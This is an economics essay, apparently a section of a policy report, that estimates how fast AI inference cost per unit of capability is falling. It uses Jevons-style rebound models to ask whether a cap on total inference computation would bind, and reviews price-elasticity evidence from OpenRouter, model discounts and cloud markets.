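The month effects show how the price of a given level of ability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7. Using other tests or other ways of handling errors in the ability scale gives annual factors of 1.4 to 2.4. An OECD index that covers more kinds of model fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, a factor of 2.4 a year. These figures include the effect of cheaper hardware, so any reduction in FLOP would be smaller if markups stayed the same.

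Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models fell by 7 percent a year, and the average list price of all models on sale rose by 7 percent. The fall in price at a fixed level of ability came from new models that were better than older ones at a similar price. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026.

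This is hard to reconcile with Roodman's factor of 13 a year. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because one very cheap new model can set a record low while barely moving an average over hundreds of models. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among the more capable models, and it fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the capability threshold. Part of the remaining gap may come from measuring different things, because a model that answers in fewer tokens lowers Roodman's cost per question but not Zhu's price per token. Zhu looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record lows, so they can't settle the disagreement.

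Zhu's check for leaked test questions may matter more. Of the nine tests Zhu could check, six showed a pattern that could mean questions had leaked into models' training data. Without those six, the ranking of models hardly changes, but the price at fixed ability falls by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 a year. If cheap models have learned the tests better than the work, any study that holds a test score fixed will exaggerate how much the computation needed for useful tasks has fallen.

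*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by price and fits a trend to each tier, using about 60 notable launches and price changes from 2020 to early 2026. The price of economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, halved every 1.10 years, falling by a factor of 1.9 each year. The price of mid-tier models, which cost up to $5, halved every 1.55 years, falling by a factor of 1.6 each year. Flagship models, which cost more than $5, show no clear trend.

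Du's rates don't measure the price of a fixed quality, and they probably understate its fall by a wide margin. A flagship's successor that costs $4 counts as a mid-priced model, so a flagship price can never fall below $5, however cheap that level of ability becomes. Models in each tier also improved over the period.

Du attributes practically all of the fall in cost to better software and model design, and none to hardware. But that share is a remainder, so it would also include the effects of price wars and selling at a loss. There is some evidence in Du's data that these matter. Prices began falling faster around May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model for $0.55, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes the gap as evidence of market power. If that is right, much of what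 buyers saved by switching was OpenAI's markup.

### Why training efficiency is a different quantity

Estimates of algorithmic progress in training are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. Ho and a different group of colleagues had earlier studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

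An analysis from MIRI gives a much higher figure for "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model as good as one that already exists. Its method yields a 16- to 60-fold fall per year, though the analysis gives about 20-fold as an overall guess. Critics object that a few inefficient models drive the result. If the first model to reach some level used far more computation than necessary, the next model to reach that level will look like a huge advance.

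In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. If the estimates were too high, studies that relied on them have probably understated recent progress in training.

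None of these rates carries over directly to inference. A developer that trains as efficiently as possible spends extra computation partly on a larger model and partly on more training text. The number of parameters then grows only with the square root of training computation, a rule of thumb that Gundlach and colleagues also use. The FLOP per token depend mainly on the active parameters, so for models of similar design:

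FLOP per token ∝ parameters ∝ √(training FLOP)

If a new method needs a sixth of the training FLOP to reach a given ability, the model can be about 2.4 (√6) times smaller. The earlier rate of 2.7 times a year would make the model 1.6 times smaller each year. Even MIRI's 16 to 60 times would make it only 4 to 8 times smaller, which is much closer to the estimates from prices.

Developers can do better than the square root by training a small model far beyond the point that would be efficient if only training computation mattered. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut inference computation about tenfold. This saves FLOP on every later token without any new algorithm, and distillation has a similar effect. The extra training is possible only while developers can keep increasing their training computation, so a limit on training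 like Aguirre's would restrict it. An inference cap on its own would probably make developers rely on it more.

Some advances in training also help only large models. In retraining experiments that Tadepalli cites, nearly all of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The other changes improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. An advance that greatly reduces the compute needed to train the largest models may therefore do little for the small models that answer everyday questions.

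### What buyers pay

As a given level of ability gets cheaper, many buyers move to a better model and keep paying about as much as before. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 for this reason. Their data came from the model marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

The average price per token stayed constant that year. If a FLOP became 1.4 times cheaper and markups didn't change, the average token must have used about 1.4 times as many FLOP as the year before, or more if markups shrank. So the computation per token needed for a fixed quality could have fallen threefold even as the average token sold used more.

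Spending data from the financial company Ramp suggest the opposite. According to Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026), businesses' average cost per million tokens dropped by three quarters in a year. Backlist is relaying a social media post, so this is weak evidence. Both findings could be right, since they cover different buyers and perhaps different months. AI agents could also explain some of the drop. Most of what they send is cached text, and sellers charge about a tenth as much for it as for new text. The average price therefore falls as agents' share of use grows, even if every list price stays the same.

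The cost of getting the best available result has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on a test cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. List prices for top models have moved in jumps. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o, weeks after launching the small reasoning model o3-mini at $1.10.

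By March 2026, input prices for the 318 models that Du collected from OpenRouter ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, with a median of $0.27. List prices then changed little. The lowest price was the same in July and August 2026 for 72 percent of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both months. But new models such as GPT-5.6 Luna kept making it much cheaper to get the ability of older models. By mid-2026, a buyer satisfied with the quality of early 2025 could pay a tiny fraction of the old price, while one who always wanted the best model would have saved little or nothing.

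### Rates for the later calculations

Tadepalli combines four estimates into a single rate for the fall in computation at fixed performance. Tadepalli gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.2 times a year for inference, because it is closest to the quantity of interest, and splits the other half equally among the estimates of 2.7 for training language models, 2.5 for image recognition, and 1.1 from the retraining experiments after gains that depend on scale are removed. The pooled rate is 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

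Later sections use three rates for the yearly fall in FLOP per token at fixed quality: 1.5, 3 and 8 times. The low rate is the bottom of Tadepalli's range and fits Zhu's slower market-wide falls. The middle rate is Gundlach and colleagues' rounded estimate. It probably includes some savings that don't reduce FLOP, which would make it too high, but Roodman's more recent data suggest faster progress, and it is hard to say which correction should be larger. The high rate is roughly Roodman's 13 times a year with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, and it assumes that lower markups and busier chips contributed almost nothing.

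In these calculations, hardware cost per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year. The lower figure comes from Rahman's 30 percent improvement in performance per dollar, and the upper figure is the rate that Roodman and Bye's comparison implies.

| Quantity | Yearly fall | Fall over four years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token at fixed quality, low | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| FLOP per token at fixed quality, middle | 3 times | 81 times |
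| FLOP per token at fixed quality, high | 8 times | about 4,100 times |
| Hardware cost per FLOP | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 2.9 to 5.1 times |

The middle and high rates come from the cost of completing a fixed test, so they already include any change in how many tokens the same work takes. If people use more tokens because they give AI longer or harder jobs, the extra tokens count as growth in demand.

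The high rate would be hard to sustain for four years. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token. If the entire reduction in computation came from shrinking that number, a model of equal ability would need about 6 billion after four years at the low rate and 400 million at the middle rate. At the high rate it would need only 8 million, which seems far too few to hold the information stored in Kimi.

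## What happens to the Jevons effect when total computation is fixed?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal sooner. Many people at the time expected them to make the coal last longer, but Jevons wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it.

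Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of works times the coal each one burns. If ironmasters learn to make a ton of iron with less coal, their profits rise, which attracts new investment, and the price of iron falls. Buyers then want more iron, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. In Scotland, the coal used per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its old level while total consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Jevons also pointed to Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which burned almost no coal in total because it wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run.

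The Scottish figures don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency. Railways, population and incomes were also growing, and each would have raised demand for iron anyway. John Maynard Keynes thought in 1936 that Jevons's case about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

### Partial rebound and the full Jevons effect

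Economists now measure the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

If a new engine uses 20 percent less fuel per mile and its owner then drives 10 percent further, fuel use falls by 12 percent instead of 20. The rebound is 40 percent, the share of the expected saving lost to extra driving. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total fuel use rises. This is the Jevons effect, which energy economists also call backfire.

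More driving is only the most direct kind of rebound. *Energy Conservation More Effective With Rebound Policy* (van den Bergh, 2010) lists 14 kinds. For example, owners may buy larger machines or spend the money they save on something else that uses energy. A more efficient technology can also spread to industries that could not afford it before, as the steam engine did. Ten such effects of 2 percent each would add up to a rebound of 20 percent.

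Most estimates of the rebound effect for energy are well below 100 percent. *Nature comment*, a post by a co-author of a *Nature* article that called the effect overplayed, puts it mostly between 5 and 30 percent. Estimates for whole economies are higher. Alcott (2010), in *Perhaps we should try what works*, gives a range of 40 to 52 percent from two British research groups, and van den Bergh cites a study that found backfire from a general improvement in Scottish industry's energy efficiency. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner reviewed the literature and called the continued attention to backfire in policy debates largely unwarranted.

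These figures are a poor guide to AI. Van den Bergh notes that rebound tends to be larger where energy is a large part of total cost and where many industries can use the technology. Fuel is a small part of the cost of most products, so even a large fuel saving barely changes their price. But computation is most of the cost of producing a token, and many industries can use tokens.

### Demand for computation without a cap

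A small model shows when more efficient AI would need more computation in total. Let T be the number of tokens people buy and p the price of a token:

T = A × p^(−e)

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. For larger changes, halving the price multiplies use by 2^e. A is the overall size of demand, which grows when AI gains customers or becomes useful for more things. If sellers compete until the price only covers cost, then

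p = k × f

where f is the FLOP per token and k is the hardware cost per FLOP. The demand for computation, D, is the number of tokens times the FLOP each one takes:

D = f × T = A × k^(−e) × f^(1−e)

Cheaper hardware always raises D. Halving k multiplies D by 1.4 if e is 0.5, and by 4 if e is 2.

A fall in f can raise or lower D, depending on the elasticity e. If f falls to a quarter of its previous value and e is 2, people buy 16 times as many tokens and D quadruples. If e is 1, they buy four times as many and D doesn't change. If e is 0.5, they buy only twice as many and D halves. D would have fallen by 75 percent if people had bought the same number of tokens, so in this last case the rebound is one third of the expected saving.

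The dividing line is 1 because the demand for computation depends on total spending. In this model, all spending on tokens pays for computation, so D equals total spending divided by k. With k constant, people use more computation only if cheaper tokens lead them to spend more in total, which happens only when e is above 1. Early short-run estimates of e by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, are just above 1, too close to establish whether cheaper tokens increase total spending.

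Even without a Jevons effect from better algorithms, the demand for computation can grow, because hardware gets cheaper at the same time. Suppose that in a year f falls by a factor of g and k by a factor of h. Then D changes by a factor of h^e × g^(e−1), so it rises if

e > ln g / (ln g + ln h)

If FLOP per token falls by a factor of 3 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.4, the threshold elasticity is 0.77. The ranges adopted earlier for these two rates give thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. So demand for computation could rise at an elasticity of, say, 0.9, even if A never grew.

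### Demand under a binding cap

Now let C be a cap on total computation. When D is above C, sellers can produce only C/f tokens, and the price of a token, P, rises to match:

C/f = A × P^(−e), so P = (A × f / C)^(1/e)

Dividing by f gives the market price of a FLOP:

P/f = (A/C)^(1/e) × f^((1−e)/e)

Subtracting the cost, k, gives the scarcity price:

scarcity price = (A/C)^(1/e) × f^((1−e)/e) − k

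If e is above 1, a fall in f would increase total computation in an uncapped market. Under the cap, total computation can't rise, so the price of a FLOP rises instead. If e is below 1, a fall in f lowers the price of a FLOP.

The table applies these formulas when f falls to a quarter of its starting value. In both cases, a FLOP initially costs 1 to provide and sells for 4.

| | e = 2, before | e = 2, after | e = 0.5, before | e = 0.5, after |
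|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Tokens produced | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Market price of a token | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Market price of a FLOP | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Scarcity price of a FLOP | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Demand at cost, as a multiple of the cap | 16 | 64 | 2 | 1 |

Users get four times as many tokens in both cases, because the number of tokens depends only on C and f. With e = 2, the price per token only has to halve for people to buy them all. Each FLOP now produces four times as many tokens, each worth half as much, so a FLOP is worth twice as much as before. The cap therefore binds more tightly, even though users get more tokens at a lower price. With e = 0.5, demand responds less to price, so the price has to fall to a sixteenth before people buy four times as many tokens. A FLOP is then worth a quarter as much as before, which equals its cost in this example,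 so the cap is about to stop binding.

The results for e = 0.5 depend on a FLOP initially selling for at least four times its cost. Under the example cap, a FLOP initially sells roughly at cost, so its price cannot fall. Demand for computation would drop to half the cap, the price of a token would fall to a quarter of its original level, and people would buy twice as many tokens. With e = 2, the example cap would start to bind firmly. The price of a FLOP would double and the price of a token would halve. Users would still be worse off than without the cap, because without it the price of a token would fall to a quarter of its original level and people would buy 16 times as many tokens.

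More demand at a given price counteracts these gains. The formula for P shows that tokens get cheaper under a binding cap only while A × f is falling. Even if f falls by two-thirds in a year, the price of a token rises if A more than triples in that time.

### How tightly does a cap bind?

The word "tight" can refer to unmet demand, the market price of a FLOP or the scarcity price. Unmet demand is the amount by which demand at cost exceeds the cap. When the cap binds, the three are connected:

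market price of a FLOP / cost of a FLOP = (D/C)^(1/e)

The same unmet demand can therefore lead to very different prices. In the table, the price of a FLOP starts at four times its cost in both cases, but demand at cost is 16 times the cap when e is 2 and only twice the cap when e is 0.5. Buyers with elastic demand want much more compute at a low price but readily give it up when the price rises.

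The measures also don't always move together. Suppose the hardware cost per FLOP, k, halves while a cap binds, and nothing else changes. The market price of a FLOP stays at 4, because k doesn't appear in its formula, so users notice no difference. But the scarcity price rises from 3 to 3.5, and unmet demand also rises. The whole saving goes to whoever owns the right to run the computation.

Now suppose e is 0.8, a FLOP again sells for four times its cost, and both kinds of progress happen together, with f falling to a quarter of its earlier value and k to half. Demand at cost rises from 3 to 4 times the cap, so the cap is tighter by that measure. But the market price of a FLOP falls from 4 to 2.8 and the scarcity price falls from 3 to 2.3, so the cap is looser by the other two measures.

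The measures serve different purposes. If the law holds prices down, unmet demand best predicts how long the queues will be. Companies planning their budgets care about the market price. The scarcity price is also the profit from running a FLOP illegally, so inspectors should expect more cheating as it rises. None of the measures indicates how much AI can do under the cap, since the number of tokens in the table quadruples whether the scarcity price rises or falls.

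### Caps as a cure for rebound

Ecological economists proposed capping resources partly because of rebound. They often write environmental impact as the product of population, affluence and technology, where technology means the impact per unit of consumption. In van den Bergh's account, Alcott argues that policies aimed at one of these factors can fail because the others may grow in response, and that governments should limit impact directly instead. *Sustainability politics*, Alcott's (2013) doctoral thesis, likewise contrasts capping resource inputs directly with trying to reduce them through population, consumption per person or efficiency. The same reasoning applies to D = f × T, because T can still rise when a policy lowers f, whereas a cap limits D itself.

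Van den Bergh compares five kinds of policy: information campaigns, technical standards, taxes, subsidies for saving energy, and tradable permits under a total cap. Of these, only permits both raise the price of energy and cap its use. When efficiency or growth increases demand, the price of a permit rises until use fits under the cap. A tax also raises the price, but people can still use more if they pay.

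Issues in Science and Technology's *When Good Intentions Backfire* (2017) lists taxes on emissions, along with limits, as safe from rebound. In this model, a tax is safe only if the government keeps adjusting it. In the first column of the table, a tax of 3 per FLOP would hold computation at C. After f fell to a quarter, the same tax would let computation quadruple, and the government would have to raise it to 7 to prevent that. To set the right tax, the government would have to keep estimating f and the elasticity, whereas a permit market would reach the new price without anyone knowing either.

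The drawback of a cap is that it fixes the quantity of computation and leaves all the uncertainty in the price. *A panacea to unsustainable consumption?* (Kelly, 2024), a review of research on resource caps, identifies greater price volatility as the main disadvantage of tradable permits compared with taxes. In the model, a 10 percent rise in demand at cost would raise the price of a FLOP by about 5 percent if e is 2, but by 21 percent if e is 0.5.

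*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies Alcott's argument to AI. People's time and attention eventually limited earlier uses of computers, such as video streaming. But reasoning models keep giving better answers with more computation, so Wiesner and colleagues expect users to put any saving into longer reasoning. They suggest capping the energy available to data centers, or giving people and institutions "compute budgets". Their claim that demand has no saturation point is debatable, but the case for a cap doesn't depend on it, because total use can't exceed an enforced cap whatever the elasticity of demand.

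A FLOP cap stops efficiency gains from raising total FLOP. It would probably also reduce the electricity that inference uses, since chips need less energy per operation each year. But it doesn't stop AI output from growing, which matters if the purpose is to limit what AI can do.

Gillingham and colleagues argue that rebound usually improves economic efficiency, because people gain from the additional use. At the start of the table, one more FLOP would be worth 4 to a buyer and cost 1 to provide. Preventing its use is a net loss unless it would do at least 3 worth of harm to other people. Supporters of an inference cap therefore have to argue that the computation itself is harmful or dangerous, not just that a Jevons effect exists.

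### Leakage and political pressure

Activity can move outside a cap even when the cap holds exactly. Kelly notes that a cap in one place may lose some of its effect when industries or investment move to places without one. This would be a bigger problem for inference than for steel or cement, because a prompt can reach a data center abroad in a fraction of a second. If a FLOP sells at home for four times its cost, a customer who buys it abroad at cost saves 75 percent. Enough customers would do this to keep the home price from ever rising very far. A low scarcity price under a national cap might therefore mean only that much of the inference has moved abroad.

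A worldwide cap like the example cap would close that route if every country enforced it. Kelly considers global resource caps the best in theory but hard to achieve, since countries have struggled to agree even on carbon. Some computation would still escape the cap, such as integer arithmetic not counted under the law or work done on computers too small for inspectors to find. Extra training to make models cheaper to run would be legal, since the example cap doesn't cover it, but the world's total computation would keep growing.

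Governments would come under pressure to raise the cap too. Kelly reports that existing permit systems tend to have lenient caps and light regulation because governments don't want to raise costs for important industries. Kelly's review found no caps on minerals. In the model, if e is above 1, better algorithms raise the scarcity price, which increases the pressure on the government. AI users could point to a growing amount of valuable work that the law prevents, even though they were getting more done than ever.

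The owners of allowances might want the opposite. Kelly describes researcher Beth Stratford's concern that resource caps create large profits for whoever controls the scarce resource. If e is 0.5, raising the cap by 1 percent lowers the price of a FLOP by about 2 percent, so the owners' total income falls and they have good reason to oppose the change. If e is 2 and a FLOP sells for four times its cost, they would gain from a slightly higher cap as long as they received the new allowances free. A government could avoid giving them this income by auctioning the allowances.

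### What changes when the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is probably that elasticity is the same at every price. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of whether cryptocurrency miners would save electricity by doing useful calculations, also works through a case in which demand is a straight line, so elasticity falls as the price falls. In its example, T = 1 + 3 × (1 − p), with k equal to 1, and the elasticity is 3 at the starting price of 1. As f falls, demand for computation rises by a third, peaking when f reaches two thirds, and returns to its starting level when f reaches one third. When f reaches a quarter, demand is 19 percent below its starting level, whereas a constant elasticity of 3 would have predicted a sixteenfold increase. A cap could therefore bind for a few years and then stop binding, and early measurements of elasticity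 would not predict this.

Elasticity could also rise as AI gets cheaper. Savery's steam engine used almost no coal in total, while its more efficient successors used vast amounts once they were cheap enough to replace horses. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents. When tokens get cheaper, developers redesign their agents to reason for longer, keep more text in memory and use more tools, so each job takes more tokens. Under the paper's assumptions, this makes demand for computation highly elastic. The paper's supporting simulation contains only the mechanisms already in its theory, so it adds little evidence about real markets. If the paper is right, elasticities measured over a few weeks will be too low, because redesigning an agent takes time. A binding cap, however, would push developers to build agents that do the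 same job with fewer tokens.

Another assumption of the model is that users pay only for computation. Suppose a company spends 2 on tokens for a task and 8 on people who prepare and check the work. If f falls to a quarter of its value, the cost of the task falls from 10 to 8.5. Even if the elasticity of demand for the task is 2, the company does only 38 percent more tasks, and its demand for computation falls by 65 percent. Demand for the task is much less elastic with respect to the price of tokens than with respect to the cost of the whole task. The elasticity with respect to the token price would rise if AI also did the checking.

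The assumption that sellers compete fits open models better than closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens never reached 30 percent. Some of the price gap may reflect quality that tests miss, but some is probably markup. Suppose sellers charge twice their costs and e is 1. If they charged only their costs, people would want twice as much computation as they use now, so a cap at current use would leave half of that demand unmet even though no price had changed. Subtracting cost from the market price would also overstate the scarcity price, because the difference would include the existing markup. The price of a tradable allowance would be a better measure.

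A company that held many of the allowances could raise the price of computation by leaving some of them unused. When e is 0.5, withholding 1 percent of the world's permitted computation raises the price of a FLOP by about 2 percent. Withholding is more likely to be profitable when fewer companies hold the allowances, and it would make the cap tighter than lawmakers intended.

Finally, tokens differ in quality, and a binding cap changes which ones people buy. Suppose a small model's answer takes 1 unit of computation and is worth 5 to the user, while a large model's answer takes 10 units and is worth 30. At a price of 1 per unit, the user gains 20 from the large model and 4 from the small one. At a price of 4, the user still gains 1 from the small model but would lose 10 on the large one. A higher scarcity price therefore moves users to smaller models, and the average FLOP per token falls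 even without better algorithms. When the price of a FLOP falls, users move back to larger models. Progress under a cap might then improve answers while changing the number of tokens very little.

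## How strongly does AI use respond to price?

Nobody has measured the price elasticity of the whole AI market. Researchers have measured how use changes when one company charges less than its rivals for the same model, and when a few models are discounted. Either kind of price cut brings in some new use and also takes customers from other sellers. Only the new use adds to the world's demand for computation, so these elasticities are probably too high for the market as a whole, at least over a few weeks. Over several years, the market's response could be larger than any of these estimates, because people take time to find new uses for cheaper AI.

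### Sellers of the same model

The short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. More than 20 companies sell some of the open models there, often at very different prices. Closed models cost nearly the same wherever a customer buys them, so Demirer and colleagues used only open ones. Each of their 32,539 observations gives the tokens that one seller processed for one model on one day. They fitted this equation:

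ln(tokens) = −e × ln(price) + controls + fixed effects

The price is what the seller charges for prompt tokens. The controls are the seller's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest text it accepts. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each value of a category, such as each day or each model, and it removes whatever the observations with that value have in common.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
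|---|---|---|
| All models and sellers on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Sellers of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Sellers of the same model on the same day, relative to each seller's usual level | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low, because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the response to price. The second avoids this problem, but a cheap seller might also be more reliable or better known. The third adjusts for each seller's usual popularity, so it depends on whether a seller gains tokens when its price falls relative to its rivals' on the same day. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

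A single seller's elasticity overstates the response of the market because it includes use taken from other sellers. Suppose two sellers each process 100 tokens a day. If one cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 tokens, 9 of them from the other seller's customers, its own elasticity is about 1.1. If both cut their prices by 10 percent, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains only 2 tokens of new use. The elasticity of the market is then 0.2.

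The split between 9 and 2 is invented, and the third estimate's method cannot measure the real split. It compares sellers on the same day, which removes anything that raised everybody's use that day, including a general fall in prices. Demirer and colleagues infer, without measuring it, that the market's elasticity must be well below 1.11, and therefore below 1. Cheaper tokens increase total spending only when elasticity is above 1, so the researchers reject a Jevons effect in the short run.

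A small short-run response to price doesn't rule out a larger one in the long run. Companies may need months to decide whether to use AI and for what, so a price change that does little in a week could matter a lot over several years. Demirer and colleagues point out that use on OpenRouter grew hugely while the price of a given level of AI capability fell.

An elasticity of 1.11 is rather low for sellers of an identical product, since customers could easily switch between them. Many customers may not check prices often. Some of the switching was automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose the seller for a customer and takes price into account. The sample is also unusual, since programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens and the customers were disproportionately young technology companies.

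The input price is also becoming a worse measure of what customers pay. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which launched in September 2026 at the same input and output prices as its predecessor but with a 75 percent lower price for cached text. Coding agents resend so much cached text that Woolf estimates the model costs 70 to 75 percent less to use. A study based on input prices would record no price cut and would attribute any extra use to something else.

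Demirer and colleagues also looked for jumps in total use when major new models came out in 2025 and found only one clear case, xAI's cheap coding model Grok Code Fast 1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add use without taking it from other popular models. Both models that appeared to expand the market were cheap, which may matter, but two cases are too few to estimate an elasticity.

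### Competing products

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, includes closed models. It uses 27 weeks of OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly ever changed in that time, so there was almost no price variation from which to estimate a response. Lisk therefore grouped 53 models into 20 products, each containing one developer's flagship, mid-range or cheap models, and used the average price customers paid for each product.

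This average falls whenever customers move to a cheaper model within the group, even if no seller changes a price. Lisk therefore used only the price variation that could be predicted from competitive conditions, such as the number of rival products and the quality of the developer's other models. The method assumes that these conditions affect demand for a product only through its price and its position among similar products. That is debatable, since a developer's best model may well attract customers to its cheaper ones.

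Lisk also had to assume how large the potential market was, because OpenRouter's data don't include people who bought elsewhere or not at all. The average elasticity is 0.78 if the potential market is twice the observed use, 1.10 if it is 1.5 times, and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times, though other results become unstable at 2.5. At 3 times the observed use, the model fails and implies that higher prices increase use.

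Like the estimates for sellers of one model, these figures include switching. Customers moved much more readily between two open products or two closed ones than between an open product and a closed one. If all prices fell together, nobody would gain from switching, and the response in Lisk's model would equal the price coefficient times the share of the potential market that is not using OpenRouter:

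0.211 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1

Lisk's model does not measure the price elasticity of the whole market, because it assumes that total use is half of the potential market in every week. Any growth in total use therefore counts as growth in the potential market, whatever caused it. Weekly tokens in the data roughly tripled over the period, and the model cannot be used to work out how much of that came from lower prices.

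### The OpenRouter discounts of summer 2026

Much larger price changes followed. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Luna (small), Terra (medium) and Sol (large). From July 27 to August 14, 2026, customers who bought Luna or Terra through OpenRouter paid half price. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens, and by 20 percent for Terra, to $2 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Sol's price stayed the same. With both reductions, OpenRouter customers paid 10 percent of the original price for Luna and 40 percent for Terra for most of this period.

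OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use in those 19 days with the 19 days before. Luna's tokens rose 13.8 times, Terra's 5.6 times and Sol's 1.1 times. If elasticity is constant, it equals the log of the increase in use divided by the log of the fall in price:

Luna: ln 13.8 / ln 10 = 1.1

Terra: ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 = 1.9

The discount was only 50 percent for the first three days, so averaging the log discounts over all 19 days raises the elasticities to about 1.3 and 2.0. Assuming that Luna and Terra would otherwise have grown as fast as Sol lowers them to 1.2 and 1.8.

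These elasticities are for two products whose combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 percent to 7.8 percent. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' shares, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models.

Other developers' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell during the discounts, but their token use rose gently, according to OpenRouter. OpenAI's total tokens nearly doubled while its share went from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, which implies that total use on OpenRouter grew by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Sol's use grew by 11 percent without any discount, so there is little sign that the discounts enlarged the market. They could have added anywhere from nothing, if every extra Luna and Terra token replaced one from another model, to about 8 percent of total use, if every extra token was new use.

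OpenAI launched Luna, Terra and Sol on July 9, so use of all three was probably still growing when the discounts on Luna and Terra began. But some Sol customers may have switched to the discounted models. If so, Sol's growth understates how much use of Luna and Terra would have grown without discounts, and the elasticities above are too high.

Customers may also have changed where they bought. The half-price offer applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so a company that normally bought Luna from OpenAI could save money by sending the same work through OpenRouter. Sol later got its own 50 percent discount, and its use on OpenRouter jumped at once. But that discount ran at only two resellers, according to *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026), so part of the jump could be work that people had previously sent straight to OpenAI.

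A temporary discount also encourages people to do work early. paddo writes that on August 16 DeepSeek began charging twice as much at peak hours, a policy that makes most sense if some customers can wait a few hours. Developers who had documents to classify in September could likewise have classified them in early August. If many did, usage would rise more during a short sale than after a permanent price cut of the same size.

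The prices of Luna and Terra doubled when the half-price offer ended, but average use over the next six days was 1.38 times as high as during the discounts. OpenRouter wrote in its announcement of the analysis that the increase came mostly from a few very large customers. About 32 percent of the customers who had used the models during the discounts used them afterward, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. So a short discount can lead to lasting use, which is one reason to expect a larger response to price in the long run, but six days of data are not enough to measure the long-run response.

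### Cloud computing and a simulation

People have rented computers by the hour for much longer than they have bought tokens. Hull and Sattath found no estimate of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, but they found three studies of cloud computing. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, when the market was young. In a 2026 working paper, Jin, Peng and Wang found average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above 1. Brand and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market where customers can choose between regular machines and cheaper ones that the provider may take back.

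The studies use different methods and customers, so the difference between 1.2 and 0.5 may have nothing to do with the market maturing. They also measure demand for rented machines, which is different from demand for AI output. If a better model halves the computation that a task needs, the customer's cost falls even though the price of renting the machine hasn't changed. The cloud studies are most relevant to cheaper hardware, and they suggest that established users respond to it less than proportionally.

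Zhang and Zhang's figure of 1.42 comes from a simulation, not from market data. Halving the price in the simulation led developers to build agents with 45 percent more reasoning depth and 38 percent more memory. Zhang and Zhang built that kind of response into the model, so the figure is not evidence of how real developers behave.

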